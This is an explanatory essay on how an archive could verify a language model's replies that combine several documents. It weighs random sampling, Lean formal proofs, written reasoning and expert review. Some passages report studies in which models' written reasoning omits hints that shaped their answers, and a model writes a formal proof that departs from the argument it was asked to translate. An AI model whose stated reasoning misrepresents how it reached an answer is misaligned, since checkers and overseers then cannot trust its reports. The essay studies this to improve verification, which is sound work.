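If these four points are true, the archive can find out how well the model reports individual documents but will know much less about replies that combine them. All four are at least partly true, but there is a response to each.

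### Testing a sample of combinations

A set of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2) and 166,167,000 groups of three (1,000 × 999 × 998 ÷ 6). If a person took ten minutes to check what the model concludes from each pair, checking the pairs alone would take 83,250 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work.

These figures overstate the problem because most pairs of documents are unrelated. If each document shares a person, place or thing with ten others, only 5,000 pairs remain, along with up to 45,000 groups of three in which one document links the other two. That is still too many to test, and the count excludes combinations with facts from the model's weights.

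However, testers don't need to test every combination. If they check 300 replies chosen at random and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 correct replies in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This holds whether there are 5,000 possible combinations or 166 million.

The sample has to resemble the questions that visitors will ask, an assumption that conformal factuality also makes. A random sample might include very few replies about people who share a name, for example. Testers can deal with this by sorting joins into kinds, such as two people with one name, one person with two names, a comparison of dates, or a count of letters, and sampling each kind separately. Ten kinds would take 3,000 tests. This covers only the kinds of join that somebody has thought of, and it can't establish that very harmful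 mistakes are very rare, because showing that the error rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a mistake.

### Testing joins as well as facts

Strong evidence supports the premise about single facts. On *Omanic*, when models didn't write out their steps, they got the combined question right only about 60% of the time, even after answering all four sub-questions correctly. So the archive can't infer from accurate lookups that the combined replies will be accurate too.

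Software parts that work separately can fail when connected, so engineers also test the connected system. The archive can likewise test joins directly. It can also limit the model to conclusions that follow strictly from listed facts, and have a program check that they do. Any false conclusion would then have to come from a false fact, so tests on single facts would again be informative. But few interesting conclusions follow strictly from listed facts. The claim that Pell reached London at 7.15 doesn't, for example.

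### When checking is easier than finding

A conclusion can be easy to check even without a published answer to compare it with. For example, finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes 23 attempts if you divide it by each prime number in turn, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication.

A chain of facts is often easier to check than to find. It may take hours to find the obituary among 1,000 documents, but a checker who has both the register and the obituary can compare them in minutes. Aggregation is different, because someone who doubts that most of the forty mill owners complained has to reread the letters. An extrapolation can be much harder to check than to make. Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome by reading papers, but testing the idea took a clinical trial.

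It is also hard to check that a conclusion is new, because that means searching all of the literature, and a single overlooked paper could already contain it. In October 2025, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from a list named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing research that Bloom had missed.

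Developers of AI systems for research often don't report how they check for novelty. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 such systems, mostly for computing research, and found that developers had reported a method for only 38% of them. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the records needed to reproduce a run, such as logs or the seeds that fix a program's random choices.

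Nine of the systems run the whole cycle of proposing, testing and revising ideas by themselves. Ding and colleagues found an externally validated check within the cycle in only one of these nine, and that system predates language-model agents. The sample is small, and developers may have run checks that they didn't report. The two people who classified the systems also agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files.

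### What a formal proof establishes

Formal proof gives the strongest assurance when there is no reference answer. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A program accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms and earlier results. Once somebody has stated the theorem correctly in this language, checking the proof requires no expertise in the subject and works equally well for theorems that nobody has proved before.

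On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that only 127 of the 372 solved problems (34%) came with formal code. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives a higher figure, about 42% of the main results, citing the project's repository. The difference may come from later additions or a different way of counting.

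OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. A day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. The mistake invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting some of their proofs and statements. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but a count made after one day is a poor guide to how many errors remain. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects that most results are right or repairable and that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

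### What a proof checker leaves open

A proof checker can't establish that the formal theorem means what its author intended. In Lean, subtracting 1 from 0 in the natural numbers gives 0, because they don't include negative numbers. A model could therefore prove that n − 1 is at least 0 for every natural number n, and Lean would accept the proof. A reader who took the minus sign to mean ordinary subtraction, where 0 − 1 is −1, would be misled. Somebody who knows both the subject and the formal language has to read the theorem and the definitions it depends on, though this is usually far less work than reading the whole proof.

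The formal proof may also differ from the one in the manuscript. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, using the true theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and stated that neither factor is ever negative, although x − 1 is negative when x is 0. Then they asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write this argument in Lean. It produced a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, but the original was still wrong.

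This can happen because the model keeps revising the formal proof until Lean accepts it. Lean does not check whether the proof follows the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the model has to depart from it to get a proof accepted. The model could correct a wrong sign in the formal proof and leave the mistake in the manuscript for others to build on.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the proof that OpenAI published in September 2026 for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One step bounds the derivatives (rates of change) of one function using the derivatives of another. The paper states that four additional orders of derivative are enough, but the closest result in the Lean code requires five and is therefore weaker. Another step has a different bound and argument in the code than in the paper.

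They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean code gives good assurance that the theorem is true, but people still need to review the individual steps of the 166-page paper. A mathematician who wants to reuse one of those steps can't assume that Lean has checked it.

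The formal check also doesn't make a proof understandable. James Maynard, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the paper.

For claims drawn from ordinary documents, the translation into formal language can hide the most doubtful step. A program could easily prove the Kestrel reply from two formal statements:

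founder(Kestrel, Pell)

birthplace(Pell, Dundee)

But whoever wrote "Pell" in both statements had already decided that the register and the obituary refer to the same woman. The program would check only the final step, which nobody doubted, and not whether that decision was correct.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Most answers have no formal proof, so a checker has to rely on reasoning in ordinary words. To verify a single answer, she needs that reasoning to be sound, but it doesn't have to show how the model reached the answer.

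How the model reaches an answer matters for assurance, because good test results predict future replies only if the model will produce those replies in much the same way. If the model guesses "Dundee" from the word "Looms" and then writes a sound derivation to support it, it may do well on a test in which most of the loom makers come from Dundee, and then give a wrong answer about one from Perth.

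In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

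A model can follow such a hint without writing anything down, so this was a hard test of written reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to work through a hint to use it, its written reasoning nearly always showed that it had done so. Written steps therefore seem to be a more trustworthy record when the model couldn't have reached the answer without them. A four-hop question may require written steps, but a question about the capital of somebody's country probably doesn't.

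Those models are from 2025, but *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reviews experiments on hidden states that also suggest written steps can be a poor record of a model's reasoning. The polynomial example shows a related weakness in GPT-6 Astra, which was asked to translate one argument and wrote a different one.

Developers may also publish only part of the reasoning. For the October manuscripts, OpenAI released abridged summaries for 10 of the 372 families, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Such a summary may help a reader follow an argument, but it is weaker evidence of how the model found the argument than the full text is.

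The archive can change facts in copies of its documents and check whether the model's answers change too, so that it doesn't rely on the written steps alone. Testers of multi-hop reasoning can use the same method.

### How well experts check, and at what cost

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how well specialists check the work of deep research agents. The researchers recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote research questions in their own specialism, then checked the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. The claims they checked included 143 with known answers, 120 of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong, for instance by merging separate facts into a misleading statement.

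The specialists judged only 60.8% of these claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored about 84%, because most had been altered. The 60.8% does not estimate their accuracy on ordinary claims, most of which were sound. But assurance depends on finding errors, and the specialists missed at least 33 of the altered claims, even if they misjudged all 23 unaltered ones.

The specialists' accuracy rose to 80.4% after they reviewed one AI agent's verdicts and reasons, and to 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger agents. In the first round, they replaced their own wrong verdict with the agent's correct one on 22.4% of claims, and the agent misled them on only 2.8%. On another 11.2%, the specialist and the agent were both wrong, and the specialists corrected none of these mistakes, so agreement between a person and a model can give false confidence.

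Building the full collection of 944 claims from 20 reports took over 400 hours of expert work, or about 25 minutes per claim, and a difficult claim could take hours. At that rate, checking a report with 300 claims would take about 125 hours. Huang and colleagues built an automatic checker, which cost about $1.16 per claim and scored 83.4%. That score is probably too high, because the specialists had revised their labels after reading the checker's reasons.

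A pilot study also gives some support to the premise about expertise. Checkers became slower and made more errors when a report was even slightly outside their specialism. For example, an expert in training language models with rewards had trouble with a report on retrieval-augmented generation. A second checker from a neighbouring specialism often deferred to the first, so the two agreed more often, but their verdicts were no more accurate.

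Specialists can split the work of checking a conclusion that draws on several fields. One could check the papers on fish oil and another the papers on Raynaud's syndrome. They would also have to discuss what they read, because neither would otherwise notice if the two sets of papers measured "blood viscosity" differently.

Finding enough specialists may be harder. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae reports that he found seven relevant, and that only one had a formal proof. He expects mathematicians to take time to accept the results.

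### Comparing practical measures

The archive could restrict the model to quoting its sources. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) measured how long people took to verify sentences against their citations. It reports that just paraphrasing the quotations increased the time by over 40%, and that some freer answers took up to three times as long. Freer answers also tended to have more citations per sentence, up to 3.14 on average compared with 1.19 for quotations. Quoting would make each sentence quicker to check, but the visitor would have to combine the information from the register and the obituary.

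The model could instead write combined claims and mark them as inferences, for example by adding "inferred from the register and the obituary, if both refer to the same Agnes Pell." A short note like this directs the reader to the doubtful step. It works only if the model can detect its own inferences, and readers may stop noticing the notes if they appear in nearly every sentence.

A stricter rule would require a derivation, a list of premises from which the conclusion follows. A second model, or in simple cases a program, could then test whether the premises are enough. An audit trail can store derivations, but they take longer to produce and read, and they can't show whether a source is wrong.

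Expert review can bring in evidence the model never cited, such as the newspaper report of snow at York, but it is by far the slowest measure. The *DeepFact* results suggest that experts should see a model's reasons as well as the claim. The table compares how the four measures deal with three errors from earlier examples.

| Measure | Two women are called Agnes Pell | The night train was late | The model leaves out 37 letters of praise |
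|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation only | Visitor has to notice | Visitor has to notice | Not caught |
| Marked inferences | Visitor knows to check the link | Visitor knows to check, if the model marks it | Not caught |
| Derivations | Shows the assumption that they are one woman | Shows the assumption that the train was on time | Caught if the model must list every letter |
| Expert review | Caught if the expert checks family records | Caught if the expert looks for reports of delays | Caught if the expert reads all the letters |

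The archive could also make a narrower claim in its assurance case. It could let the model combine at most two documents, require a derivation each time, and let the model count letters only when the reply lists them all. Before the service opens, an archivist could check 300 random replies, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes each, and repeat the check whenever the archive changes the model. Visitors would get fewer answers that no single document contains, but the archive would have better evidence for the ones they got.
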